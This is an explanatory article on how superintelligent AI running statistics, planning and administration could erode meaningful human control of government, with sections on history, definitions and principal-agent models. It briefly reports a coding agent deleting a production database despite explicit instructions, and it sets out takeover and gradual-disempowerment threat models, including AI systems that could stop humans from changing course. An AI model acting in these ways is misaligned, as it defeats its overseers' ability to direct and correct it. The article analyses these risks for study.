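# Superintelligent AI in charge of human affairs: the risk of losing meaningful human control over planning and governance

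## What it would mean for an AI to run human affairs, and where the worry began

Humans could lose control of government to artificial intelligence (AI). In this outcome, AI systems would produce the figures that states rely on, draw up their plans and administer their populations, and the people who hold office could no longer steer what happens. Writers have discussed this possibility since the first electronic computers. Many researchers focus on the argument that people could hand over one task after another, each time for a sensible reason, and end up unable to take the work back. This argument is less dramatic than the revolt of the machines that fiction usually depicts, and in some ways harder to answer.

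A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, which would include forecasting, drafting laws and running a department. An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks on its own, such as sending messages, moving money or running other programs, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. A system can be either one without being the other. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system, or an institution, pursues what the people it serves want. The definition includes institutions because they fail in the same way. For example, a police force that chases arrest numbers while burglaries go unsolved is badly aligned.

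### Three jobs, and how much of each to hand over

Governing a large society takes at least three kinds of work that an AI might do. Statisticians measure the society, including its population, inflation and unemployment. Planners decide what to do, such as how to set the budget and the interest rate or where to build a new hospital. Soviet and Chilean governments tried to computerise parts of planning decades ago. Administrators apply these decisions to individual people by assessing their tax, paying or stopping their benefits and granting their permits.

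How much authority an AI has within a job matters just as much. It may only advise, leaving the decision to an official who can ignore the advice. It may decide under review, so that a person can still correct or stop it, which is what human oversight refers to. Or it may decide alone, with nobody checking the individual decisions, even if someone could in principle still change the system or switch it off.

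| Job | The AI advises | The AI decides, people review | The AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | Suggests a correction to a survey estimate | Compiles the unemployment figure, which a human statistician signs off | Publishes figures from data that nobody else examines |
| Planner | Sets out options for a budget | Drafts the budget, which ministers can amend | Adjusts taxes and spending as conditions change |
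| Administrator | Flags benefit claims for an official to look at | Settles claims, and an official hears appeals | Pays, stops and penalises with no human in the process |

The arrangement in the middle column is the unstable one. An official with four minutes per file and no independent source of information reviews in name only, but from the outside this looks the same as real review, so putting a human at the top of an organisation chart does little to ensure human control. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, discuss the common argument that accidents are avoidable as long as a human approves or makes the final decision. They expect commercial pressure to deploy more autonomous systems, and they think it is unclear how oversight would work where those systems decide too fast or too obscurely for people to follow.

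### The history of the worry, 1948 to 2019

On 28 December 1948 the French newspaper *Le Monde* published a review of *Cybernetics*, in which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had just proposed a common science of control and communication in animals and machines. The reviewer, Dominique Dubarle, was a Dominican friar and philosopher trained in mathematical logic, according to *DUBARLE Dominique*, a short biographical note from Futuribles. Almost no real computers existed anywhere at the time, and none in France, according to Triclot's study of the review, *La machine à gouverner* (2010). Dubarle's examples were therefore varied: aiming devices for anti-aircraft guns, a reading machine for the blind, a machine to run a postal cheque office, and a chess player. In the text reprinted in *Règne machinal* (2021) by Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group hostile to such technology, each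 machine gathers data, works through a set problem until it has a solution, and if necessary carries out what the solution prescribes, so that one device does the work of a statistician, a planner and an administrator.

Dubarle then asked whether a machine could collect information on production and markets, use average human psychology to work out how the situation would probably develop, and eventually cover the whole system of political decisions. His reasoning came from John von Neumann's game theory, the mathematics of players who choose their moves against one another. A state with a governing machine would be the shrewdest player in every field and the only coordinator of everyone's partial decisions. It could therefore, without violence, leave every other player a choice between near-immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan.

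Dubarle thought human affairs would be hard to predict because people change how they play in response to what has just happened, so the rules of the game shift while the machine is still computing. A recent example was the Gallup poll's failure to predict Harry Truman's election victory. Dubarle thought only two conditions could make the forecasts stable. Either the mass of people stay unaware of the game, and skilled players exploit this or even arrange to keep them unaware, or people are willing to leave the decisions to one or a few privileged players. This is the most original step in the article, because it makes a passive population a condition for the machine to work, while later writers mostly treat passivity as a side effect. The feared result was a world state that used deliberate injustice to secure the "statistical happiness" of the masses.

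Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), a book for general readers, but saw a different danger. He thought the governing machine was far too crude to gain autonomous control over humanity. He feared that a person or a bloc would use such machines to tighten their hold on everybody else, or that leaders would govern by techniques as narrow and indifferent as if a machine had devised them. He also counted bureaus, armies and corporations as machines, with people for parts, and thought something like a governing machine was already running on both sides of the Cold War, where policy staffs applied a mechanical technique. On this account, the outcome can be bad even if no AI has aims of its own. But in the same chapter Wiener also warned that a learning machine need not decide as people would have decided, or in a way they could accept.

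Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had laid much of the theoretical groundwork for computing, added the machines' superior ability as a reason to expect them to take control. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester, Turing (1951) said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's Victorian satire about a people who destroy their machines for fear of them. The talk does not explain how the machines would get from being cleverer to being in charge, or why people would let them.

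By 1960 Wiener had moved somewhat closer to Turing's view. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued against the assumption that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. His evidence was modest. Checkers programs that learned from earlier games could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. But his main argument requires only that machines be faster than people, not more intelligent. A fast machine can finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and criticism then comes too late to be useful.

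An off switch does not solve this by itself, and Wiener's explanation of why is still one of the clearest. People control their actions through feedback. A patient with ataxia may have sound muscles and still fall over because they receive no signal about where their limbs are. Operators of a fast machine similarly have the switch but lack the information they need to decide when to use it. Wiener's everyday example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

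The article also uses slavery to illustrate the conflict between intelligence and obedience. A slaveholder wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but no slave can be completely both. Wiener supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. He warned that if people cannot step in once a machine is running, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really desire. Researchers would now call this an alignment problem.

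*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a *Wired* essay by the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reproduces a passage on why people would go along with AI running human affairs. The passage had troubled Joy when he read it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which reveals only on the next page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote it. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's acts murderous and criminally insane but still saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage.

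The passage describes a future in which machines do everything better than people. People would let the machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, without deliberately giving them power or having it seized. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running would become too complex for people to make intelligently, and by then switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". The passage also describes a future in which humans keep control, but only a tiny elite holds it. Since the elite would no longer need anyone's work, the rest of the population would be superfluous. The elite might kill them if it were ruthless, or, if it were kind, keep them like domestic animals, comfortable but not free.

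The passage offers no evidence for this, and "better results" need not lead to "no practical choice". A government can use a better forecaster for years while keeping the staff who could manage without it. Whether governments would pay for that spare capacity is an empirical question that the passage doesn't address. Joy also reports that the computer designer Danny Hillis, responding to Kurzweil's vision of humans merging with robots, said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis seemed at peace with that, but for anyone worried about gradually losing control, people getting used to the changes is the problem.

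Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, proposed a technical mechanism for this drift. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a failure in two parts, in place of the stock picture of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. In the first part, machine learning makes people much better at getting "what we can measure". Recorded crime is easier to count than safety, so a powerful optimiser can keep driving the recorded number down long after it has stopped having anything to do with safety. Repeated across a whole society, this becomes a slow catastrophe, even though the statistics look good. In the second part, training produces patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, much as competition does in economies and ecosystems. Once such patterns dominate a system, they can cause a sudden breakdown.

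Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, objected in the discussion below the essay that its wording hid the end state, in which AI systems control the military force and humanity could not fight back even if united. Christiano conceded a miscommunication about this but defended the emphasis. Christiano argued that the chance to act is gone long before there are robot armies, and that the failure to watch for is the earlier one, when "humans aren't able to steer the trajectory of society". Shulman doubted that this middle stage would last, because people with fairly well aligned AI would use it to build better AI and undo most of the damage, while people who had lost the power to do that would go on to lose nearly everything. That is a serious objection to any story of slow decline, though Christiano had already allowed that the period could look pretty brief to an onlooker. Christiano's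 median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

Two years later, in an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano was blunter about how hard it would be to take work back from AI. He said that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI "employees", they have no other way to get it done. He added that the system they have built could stop them from changing course, and that nearly everyone doing anything in the world, including the AI workers, would oppose the change.

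### Where AI stands in December 2026

Governments already use AI widely, mostly for advice. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a *New Statesman* investigation based on dozens of interviews, reports that a British act of parliament contains text from a large language model (software trained on vast amounts of text to generate prose). AI also summarises ministers' briefings, and the Bank of England uses machine learning to inform its interest rate decisions. In the United States, according to Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here*, the General Services Administration, which manages federal property and purchasing, plans to automate a million work hours a year after cutting nearly 40 percent of its staff. The same newsletter describes Maven, a Pentagon system that suggests strike options to a handful of operators, and cites an official's figure of more than 5,000 targets a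 day during the 2026 Iran war, compared with fewer than 100 before Maven. A person still formally decides in the British cases and in Maven, though it is unclear how much judgement a handful of operators can apply to 5,000 targets a day. None of these systems is a superintelligence, but *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* (Marshall, 2026), an opinion piece in *TIME*, sees a point approaching at which key decisions across global society could pass from humans to machines.

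### The argument in four premises

Each of the historical texts contains only part of the modern argument. Together, the parts make the following argument.

1. Handing over decisions to AI is hard to refuse. If the AI's decisions bring better results, then whoever declines them, whether an official, a firm or a country, pays a price for doing so.
2. Human oversight weakens as the handover proceeds. The decisions come faster and are harder to follow, and fewer people keep the skill and the independent information to check them.
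3. Governments that do not need people stop serving them. States have depended on their citizens for work, taxes and soldiers, and AI could supply substitutes; Jan Kulveit and co-authors call the wider process gradual disempowerment. Without this premise the argument would describe a population that may live well and cannot change course. With it, the argument also predicts neglect or worse.
4. The result is hard to reverse, because by then society runs on the AI systems and the people who might want to go back lack both the means and the alternatives.

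The conclusion is that people lose control of their societies, meaning they can no longer steer the outcomes that matter to them, even if no machine ever seizes power.

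## What control is, and the different ways of losing it

The argument ends with people losing control of their societies, so it needs a clear definition of control. Most writing about the danger leaves the word undefined. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticise this in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* and propose that control is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Travelling faster than light fails this test because it is impossible, and winning the lottery fails because nobody can do it reliably. The goal must also not be a foregone conclusion. A person who wants the sun to rise tomorrow does not control the sunrise, because it will happen anyway.

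This definition covers choosing goals as well as achieving them. It also makes control relative to a particular party and a particular goal. In Chin and colleagues' running example, a delivery company controls whether parcels arrive on time but not how a driver takes each corner. If the driver steals the truck, the company loses control to the driver. To judge whether "humans" are in control, we therefore have to specify which humans and which goal.

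### The four conditions in a health ministry

Chin and colleagues list four conditions for control, illustrated here with an invented example. A health minister has promised that nobody will wait more than 18 weeks for planned surgery, and has a fixed budget for the year.

The minister must be able to reset goals as well as set them. If a pandemic arrives, the ministry may have to suspend the 18-week promise for the larger goal of keeping people alive. Chin and colleagues give the example of a tourist who refuses to leave a blocked road, misses the flight and loses the whole holiday.

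The ministry also needs a control loop, a repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. Statisticians sense by counting the people waiting, planners decide to move money towards the hospitals with the longest queues, and administrators intervene by paying the hospitals and approving treatments. Then the statisticians count again, so the ministry can learn whether the money helped. The steps don't match the jobs perfectly, since a clerk who assesses a single claim also senses and decides on a small scale.

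The ministry needs enough capacity to deal with whatever goes wrong. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called this the law of requisite variety in 1956, and its simplest form is a counting argument. Suppose that 12 kinds of shock can hit the health service, and that no response produces the same result for two different shocks. A ministry with four responses can then bring at most four of the shocks to the result it wants. The 12 shocks will lead to at least 12/4 = 3 different results, and in general D shocks met with R responses will lead to at least D/R. A response counts only if the ministry can actually use it. Chin and colleagues give the example of a heating system that fails in a blizzard its boiler could have handled, because the owner has capped its power to save fuel.

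Lastly, the goals of hospitals and departments must be aligned with the minister's where they overlap. Their other goals can differ. But a hospital that earns a fee per operation may do the easy ones first and leave the hard cases waiting. The ministry could forbid hospitals to depart from its plan, but Chin and colleagues point out that enforcing alignment usually reduces variety. The same hospitals would then be unable to improvise in an emergency.

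### Which condition fails first

Suppose the ministry hands the three jobs to AI one at a time. Each handover puts a different condition at risk first. None has to go wrong, and AI already improves sensing in some fields, for example by finding tumours in scans.

When the AI becomes the statistician, the weak point is the control loop. The minister still has human planners and clerks and can still change the goal, but depends on the AI for the count. If the AI leaves out patients it predicts will not turn up for surgery, the list gets shorter and the minister appears to have kept the promise. The ministry then lacks feedback, like Wiener's patient with ataxia. Something similar has reportedly happened in politics. According to Chin and colleagues, pollsters' results deviated more when they used AI simulations instead of interviewing real people. At this stage the ministry can fix the problem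 cheaply by phoning a few thousand patients at random and comparing their answers with the AI's count.

When the AI becomes the planner, alignment is likely to fail first. The planner needs an objective function, a quantity to maximise, and anything measurable only approximates what the minister wants. An AI rewarded for shortening the average wait could move money towards cataract operations, which are quick and numerous, and away from dementia care, where there is no queue to shorten. A minister who notices can change the objective, but this works only while someone in the ministry can still work out what a different budget would cost. Once those people have left, the minister can still announce any goal but cannot independently tell which goals are attainable, so the ability to set goals fails next. Chin and colleagues would let AI help set operational goals, which people can check almost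 at once, but would limit it to advising on strategic ones, which are hard to check even years later.

When an AI takes over a ministry's administration, the ministry risks losing capacity, although on ordinary days it will seem to have gained some. The AI pays hospitals and approves treatments faster than the clerks did, and the clerks leave. When an unusual case then arises that only the clerks could have handled, they are no longer there. Something similar happened on a smaller scale at the payments company Klarna. In 2024 it reported that AI assistants were handling two thirds of its customer-service chats, and it shrank its workforce. Service deteriorated, especially in unusual cases, and Klarna started hiring again. Alignment can also fail before capacity is lost. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an AI system that flagged "high-risk" applicants contributed to false accusations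 of fraud against thousands of families. Chin and colleagues presume that the system had optimised for features related to nationality and income patterns.

If the AI does only one of the three jobs, the people doing the other two can catch its mistakes. Clerks hear from angry patients that the waiting list is wrong, and planners notice that a hospital with no queue keeps asking for surgeons. Giving the AI all three jobs removes these accidental checks, so the risk is larger than the sum of the three separate risks.

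### Control of the AI and control of outcomes

"Loss of control" can mean that humans can no longer direct or correct an AI system, or that they can no longer steer the outcomes that matter to them. Either can happen without the other, though many discussions assume that the first leads to the second.

A coding agent recently wiped a company's entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, use the case as an example of an AI that its users could not reliably direct, although they could easily regain control. The users briefly lost control of the agent but kept control of nearly everything else. In principle, people could lose much more control over AI and still control their own affairs. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* does not require people to control AI systems at all, as long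 as they can still set and reach their own goals. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and co-authors, argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could even increase "our effective control of the situation", since human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent. This position is coherent, but it depends entirely on alignment, because people who cannot command the AI could not correct it if its goals turned out to be slightly wrong or if their own goals changed.

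In the reverse case, people lose control even though every AI system does exactly what its user asked. For example, fake evidence now takes little effort to generate but a lot for a court to check, so the court can lose its ability to establish what happened. In Ashby's terms, AI has increased the variety of the disturbances while the court's responses have stayed the same. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If so, testing whether each AI system obeys its operator would miss much of the danger described in the four premises.

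The drawback of so broad a definition is that losing control becomes an everyday event. Chin and colleagues' own examples include people missing trains and governments losing elections. They accept this and say the important distinction is between failures from which people can recover and failures that spread. Other definitions include that distinction.

### Narrower definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "loss of control" only for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, an AI must be able to undermine control, be inclined to do so, and be deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity. A footnote distinguishes this active loss of control from a passive kind, in which human control erodes because society relies so heavily on AI for decisions. The four premises are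 almost entirely about the passive kind, which the chapter leaves aside. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly defines loss of control as having "no clear path to regaining control", but it explicitly allows for control to be lost gradually as AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

European regulators define loss of control more broadly. The code of practice for general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues note that the wiped database would count under a literal reading, though they doubt that the drafters meant this. They propose grading events by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A "deviation" does limited damage and is easy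 to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but could estimate the economic damage for only 12, eight of them bounded and four strict. They used that same estimate to grade both severity and persistence, so in practice the two scales measure the same thing. This is a weakness here because a society that ran smoothly and prosperously but could never again change course would score close to zero on both. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain, though they call loss of control a "creeping problem", since it may be hard to say when control was lost. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*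 also predicts that it will emerge gradually.

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three ways people could lose power. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. The power must be illegitimate because a good basketball coach has power over a team, with its consent and for its benefit, without disempowering anyone. Incapacitation means that people lose the power to build a decent life, such as the ability to get food and shelter or form friendships. Disenfranchisement means that humans no longer influence how civilisation develops. It can occur without much incapacitation, as it would for the well-fed, comfortable population in Kaczynski's passage. A dictator who ruled everyone else through obedient AI would not disenfranchise humanity in Bales's sense, because a human would still be making the decisions. That would still be bad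 for most citizens, so power concentration, in which a few people hold most power, needs separate treatment.

Unlike these definitions, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) requires someone to understand the decisions. It takes the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate over autonomous weapons and sets two conditions for it. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, its actions must trace back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who understands the system and can answer for what it does. A health budget that shifted money away from dementia patients because they have no waiting list would fail the tracking condition. A budget that nobody in the ministry could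 explain would fail the tracing condition, even if every line in it were right. The tracing condition is easier to apply to a weapon or a self-driving car than to a government, where thousands of people may each understand a small part of the system without anyone understanding the whole.

The differences are clear if an AI plans the health budget well and would shut down on command, but no official could draw up an alternative.

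| Definition | Have people lost control? |
|---|---|
| Chin and colleagues | Yes. Ministers can no longer tell which other goals are attainable, or reach them |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Only in the passive sense |
| EU code of practice | No. People can still direct, modify and shut down the model |
| Stix and colleagues | The case gets no grade, because it does no economic damage |
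| Bales | Partly. It becomes disenfranchisement if the same is true across society |
| Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven | Yes, if no person understands the budget well enough to answer for it |

An off switch therefore satisfies the European wording and does little for the minister, who would be switching off the only budget available.

### A monarch, a shareholder and a patient

A constitutional monarch signs every bill but does not control the law. A monarch who sincerely wanted whatever parliament passed would get every wish, but the laws would be the same if the monarch wanted something else. The monarch has formal authority, the legal right to decide, without real authority, effective control over the decision. The monarch could refuse to sign, but that would set off a constitutional crisis, so the power exists mainly on paper. The country remains under human control because parliament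 writes the bills. A rule that a person must approve everything an AI decides could easily give that person the same role, without a human parliament making the real decisions.

An index fund investor owns small parts of hundreds of companies, picked none of them, and usually leaves the voting to the fund's manager. The investor controls none of the companies, but is very much in control if the goal is to earn roughly the market average at low cost and to be able to sell on any trading day. People can evidently delegate almost everything and keep control of what they care about, as long as the goal is modest and they can get out. The comparison with government has two limits. Citizens cannot quickly sell their share in a state and buy another, and the passive investor relies on other people to study the companies and set sensible prices, which nobody would do if everyone bought the index.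 Similarly, a single ministry can safely trust an AI's figures as long as universities and newspapers still collect their own.

A patient under general anaesthetic fails all four conditions. Chin and colleagues make the same point about a comatose patient, who cannot set goals but may recover and does not automatically come to harm. Losing control is therefore not always bad, though whether it would be bad for a whole society under good management is a separate question. The anaesthetised patient chose the operation, agreed to its limits and expects to wake up within hours, but cannot wake up early and depends on the anaesthetist to regain control. Definitions that mention a "path to regaining control" do not specify who must be able to take it, which matters a great deal if only AI systems can. Colleagues, courts and relatives would notice if an anaesthetist never woke anybody up, but humanity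 as a whole has no outsiders to notice if AI systems never gave control back.

A contented population is a harder case for the definition than any of these. Chin and colleagues let whoever sets the goals decide what counts as attainable and reliable, so people who had learned to want only what the AI planner delivers would seem to meet the definition. Chin and colleagues partly address this by counting it as a failure when someone's everyday goals drift until they no longer serve that person's deeper ones, but this does not help if the deeper goals drift too. Bales notes that AI systems could influence civilisation indirectly by shaping what people prefer and believe. Bales does not call this disenfranchisement, but thinks it raises similar issues.

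### Whether humanity had control to lose

Some critics reject the discussion because they think humanity never had control and so cannot lose it. Chin and colleagues attribute this objection to Lee (2021) and also discuss a sociological version by Watson and Brezovec (2025), who argue that political systems and public debate reproduce themselves by their own logic, so outsiders can disturb them but never direct them. On this view, nobody has ever controlled a society, and the Industrial Revolution is an example of a change that nobody steered.

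Chin and colleagues reply that Watson and Brezovec's alternative to control, observing how a system works and shaping its conditions, is very close to what they themselves call control. A shepherd with a dog can get the flock into the pen without directing each sheep. That reply is partly about what the word "control" means, and the ozone layer is better evidence. Scientists detected that it was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible (chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs), the bans took effect, and the layer is gradually recovering, which makes this a complete control loop on the scale of the planet. But it is a favourable case, with one family of chemicals to ban and one clear quantity to watch, so it would be rash to infer that humanity can do the same for every problem it notices.

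The critics are right, though, that "humanity loses control" exaggerates how much control humanity as a whole has to lose. Chin and colleagues themselves say that humanity has no central authority, no explicit objectives and no control loop that anyone designed. Smaller groups have much more control. Voters can remove a government, a parliament can repeal a tax, and a health ministry can move money from one hospital to another and find out whether it helped. They could lose these abilities even if nobody has ever controlled the course of history. The evidence to look for is a change over time in what a particular ministry, parliament or electorate can still decide and carry out for itself.

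## How authority moves to whoever supplies the figures and the options

A minister can keep every legal power and still lose control of a decision to whoever knows more about it. In *Bureaucracy*, an early twentieth-century account of how trained officials run modern states, the German sociologist Max Weber described the political master as a "dilettante facing the expert". Weber thought this was true whether the master was a parliament, an elected president, a hereditary monarch or even a people voting in referendums. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees about abolishing serfdom, his officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas.

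Weber also thought that an absolute monarch was in one way weaker than a constitutional king, because he depended on his officials for information and didn't hear the public criticism of them that a constitutional king would. Officials add to their advantage in knowledge by keeping secrets, and they prefer a parliament that knows little. An AI could make a minister just as dependent without hiding anything, if nobody in the ministry could follow how it reached its figures.

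Weber thought officials have power because they know things their political masters don't, not merely because the state cannot do without them. If being indispensable were enough, slaves would have held power wherever an economy depended on their labour. The same objection applies to the argument that AI will rule because governments will need it. Anyone who argues that AI will gain power through what it knows must also explain why political masters who could find out the same things would choose not to.

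### Why a sensible minister stops checking

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, supplied one. In their model a principal, here a minister, has formal authority over a choice between projects. The minister can investigate, and learns which option is best with probability E, at a cost of cE²/2, so that each further bit of certainty costs more than the last. An adviser knows of a good option with probability e. The adviser's favourite is worth only a share α of the minister's best option. If the best option is worth 1, the minister can expect

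E + (1 − E)eα − cE²/2

The first term covers cases where the minister finds the best option and chooses it, whatever the adviser recommends. The second covers cases where the minister has learned nothing and approves the adviser's proposal, because an option worth α is better than doing nothing or choosing blindly. The third is the cost of investigating. Aghion and Tirole leave the cost function general, and the quadratic is the easiest version to calculate with.

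Investigating a little more gains the minister 1 − αe, the difference between the best option and what the adviser would have delivered on average, and takes effort worth cE. The minister stops when the two are equal, at E = (1 − αe)/c, and so investigates less when the adviser is better. The figures below use c = 1 and α = 0.9.

| Adviser knows a good option (e) | Minister finds the best option (E) | Adviser's real authority, (1 − E)e | Minister's payoff |
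|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.225 | 0.601 |
| 0.75 | 0.325 | 0.506 | 0.728 |
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.905 |

Between the first and last rows of the table, the adviser becomes twice as likely to have a proposal, and the chance that the minister has learned nothing doubles from 0.45 to 0.90, so the adviser's real authority quadruples. This happens without either of them making a mistake. The minister's payoff rises by half, and would be only 0.804 in the last row if the minister kept checking as much as before (E = 0.55).

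A minister with many decisions to make defers to an adviser sooner. Aghion and Tirole also consider a principal who has to spread the same attention over several subordinates. With ten such decisions to make, E in the first row falls from 0.55 to 0.055, even though the adviser has not improved. Urgency has a similar effect. If a project loses its value soon, the principal investigates only briefly, and if α is high enough, approves it without looking.

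All this assumes that the minister is right about α. Suppose the minister believes that α = 0.9 when it is really 0.3, and the adviser always has a proposal. The minister chooses E = 0.10 and gets 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.3 − 0.005 = 0.365. A minister who knew the true α would choose E = 0.70 and get 0.545. A minister with no adviser would get 0.5, so in this case trusting the adviser leaves the minister worse off than having no adviser.

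α measures how far an adviser agrees with whoever holds office, so an election can lower it overnight without the adviser becoming any less loyal. For example, an AI planner set up for a government that wanted growth might keep drafting plans for growth under a successor that had promised shorter working hours.

A minister who investigates can compare the best option with the adviser's proposal, and so learn something about α. The minister gets this chance in more than half of all decisions at E = 0.55, but in only one out of ten at E = 0.10, so trusting the adviser reduces the evidence that could correct that trust. The other clue is that results are worse than expected, 0.365 instead of 0.905, but the minister can notice this only if somebody other than the adviser measures the results.

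The model leaves out several things that matter for AI. It assumes that both sides know α and that α is always above zero, so the adviser's proposal is never worse on average than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole mention only in a footnote that an agent might sometimes impose very bad decisions. If the proposal did as much harm as the best option does good (α = −1), the trusting minister would end up at about −0.8. The model also assumes that the minister knows either everything or nothing about the options, whereas real ministers partly understand many of them and can ask questions. Finally, it keeps c fixed, although c would rise if the ministry's analysts left and could fall if other AI systems made checking easier.

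Another difference between human and AI advisers favours checking the AI. In the full model, the adviser chooses how much effort, e, to put in. Human subordinates put in less when the boss is likely to overrule them, so the boss has to give up some control to encourage their initiative. This reason for leaving an adviser alone doesn't apply to an AI that needs no such encouragement.

### What a biased adviser leaves out

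Aghion and Tirole's minister either learns the facts or doesn't. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an expert who knows more than the decision-maker, wants something slightly different, and chooses what to report. The expert could exaggerate, but the decision-maker would expect that and discount it, so a precise report stops being credible. In equilibrium the expert reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in. (The original proof contained errors, but Kono and Kandori (2021) confirmed the theorem and repaired it.)

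Lecture slides from Columbia University set up the usual example, in which every value of the truth between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If that value is a region's need for hospital money, and the adviser always wants spending to be 0.1 higher than the minister does, then in equilibrium the adviser can credibly say only whether the need is below or above 0.3. The minister then spends 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoints of the two intervals. The dividing line is 0.3 because an adviser who sees that need would like spending of 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints. If the adviser wanted spending only 0.01 higher than the minister did, as many as seven intervals would be possible. If the difference were 0.25 or more, the reports would carry no information.

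Even a minister whom nobody deceives loses detail, and regains it only as the adviser's preferences move closer to the minister's own. The minister could be worse off with a new AI system, because Crawford and Sobel's decision-maker knows the size and direction of the adviser's bias and allows for it, while the minister may not know the AI's. Their result concerns claims that the listener cannot verify, so much of the problem goes away if the AI attaches evidence that other people can check, such as the raw survey answers.

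### When the human experts stop looking too

Ministers also employ experts, who might notice an AI's mistakes. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapted Aghion and Tirole's model to ask who should have the final say when a human expert and an AI work on the same problem. Their AI finds the principal's best option with probability q. If the AI has the final say, the expert's work matters only when the AI finds nothing, which happens with probability 1 − q. In the simplest version of the model, the expert's own chance of finding an option is also 1 − q. That chance is 40% when the AI succeeds 60% of the time, and a perfect AI leaves the expert with no reason to work. Athey and colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". Experiments on officials who follow algorithms test whether real people do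 this.

This can make a mediocre AI worse than none. Suppose the expert's choice is worth 0.9 to the principal and the expert always finds it when there is no AI, so the principal gets 0.9. With an AI in charge, the principal gets q + 0.9(1 − q)², where q is the probability that the AI succeeds. That is only 0.725 when the AI succeeds half the time, and it doesn't get back to 0.9 until q reaches about 0.89. An employer who foresaw this might deliberately use a less reliable AI than the best available, although a perfect AI always gets the authority.

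That last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because Athey and colleagues assume that an AI that has learned the options picks the one the principal wants. They also consider a biased AI, but assume the principal knows how biased it is. Whether a superintelligence would pick what people want is an open question. Once it rarely seemed to fail, the experts who could have answered that question would have little reason to keep studying the options themselves.

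### AI in the statistical office

Statistical offices mostly use AI to sort free-text answers into official categories. If somebody writes "chef" on a labour survey form, the answer needs an occupation code before it can count in any table, and these codes determine how many people appear to work in each trade. *Transforming Zambia's Labour Force Survey Using Artificial Intelligence* (Rossow, Edison and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' codes for 1,000 survey responses with those assigned by expert officials. The best model for occupations matched the experts on 62.5% of responses, and a different model did best on industries, with 65.5%. The interviewers who had coded the answers in the field scored about 12 and 17 percentage points lower. One of the cheaper models could code a whole year's survey for less than 10 dollars.

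Changing the coder also changed the statistics on Zambia's economy. When Rossow and colleagues recoded 7,701 workers from the 2022 survey, the share in service occupations rose from 27.7% to 32.8%, while manufacturing's share of employment fell from 9.4% to 7.7% and that of farming, forestry and fishing from 25.4% to 23.7%. They suggest that Zambia may be turning into a service economy without industrialising first, which would matter a great deal for its industrial policy. They may well be right, since the models did better in the test. But they also found cases in which the models assumed the conditions of a rich country, and errors of that kind don't cancel out across thousands of answers. In some other cases, they judged that the models were right and the experts were wrong. This is encouraging about the models, but it also means that the experts' codes were already becoming unreliable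 as a standard for judging them.

Accuracy in tests can be a poor guide to accuracy in use. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) cites a model that correctly sorted 97.4% of its test data, but only 41.4% of expenditure in real, unlabelled data from discount shops. According to *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (2025), Statistics Spain's coding tool, CodIA, reached an accuracy of 0.63 when it had to give a single code. CodIA's text classifier is much simpler than a large language model.

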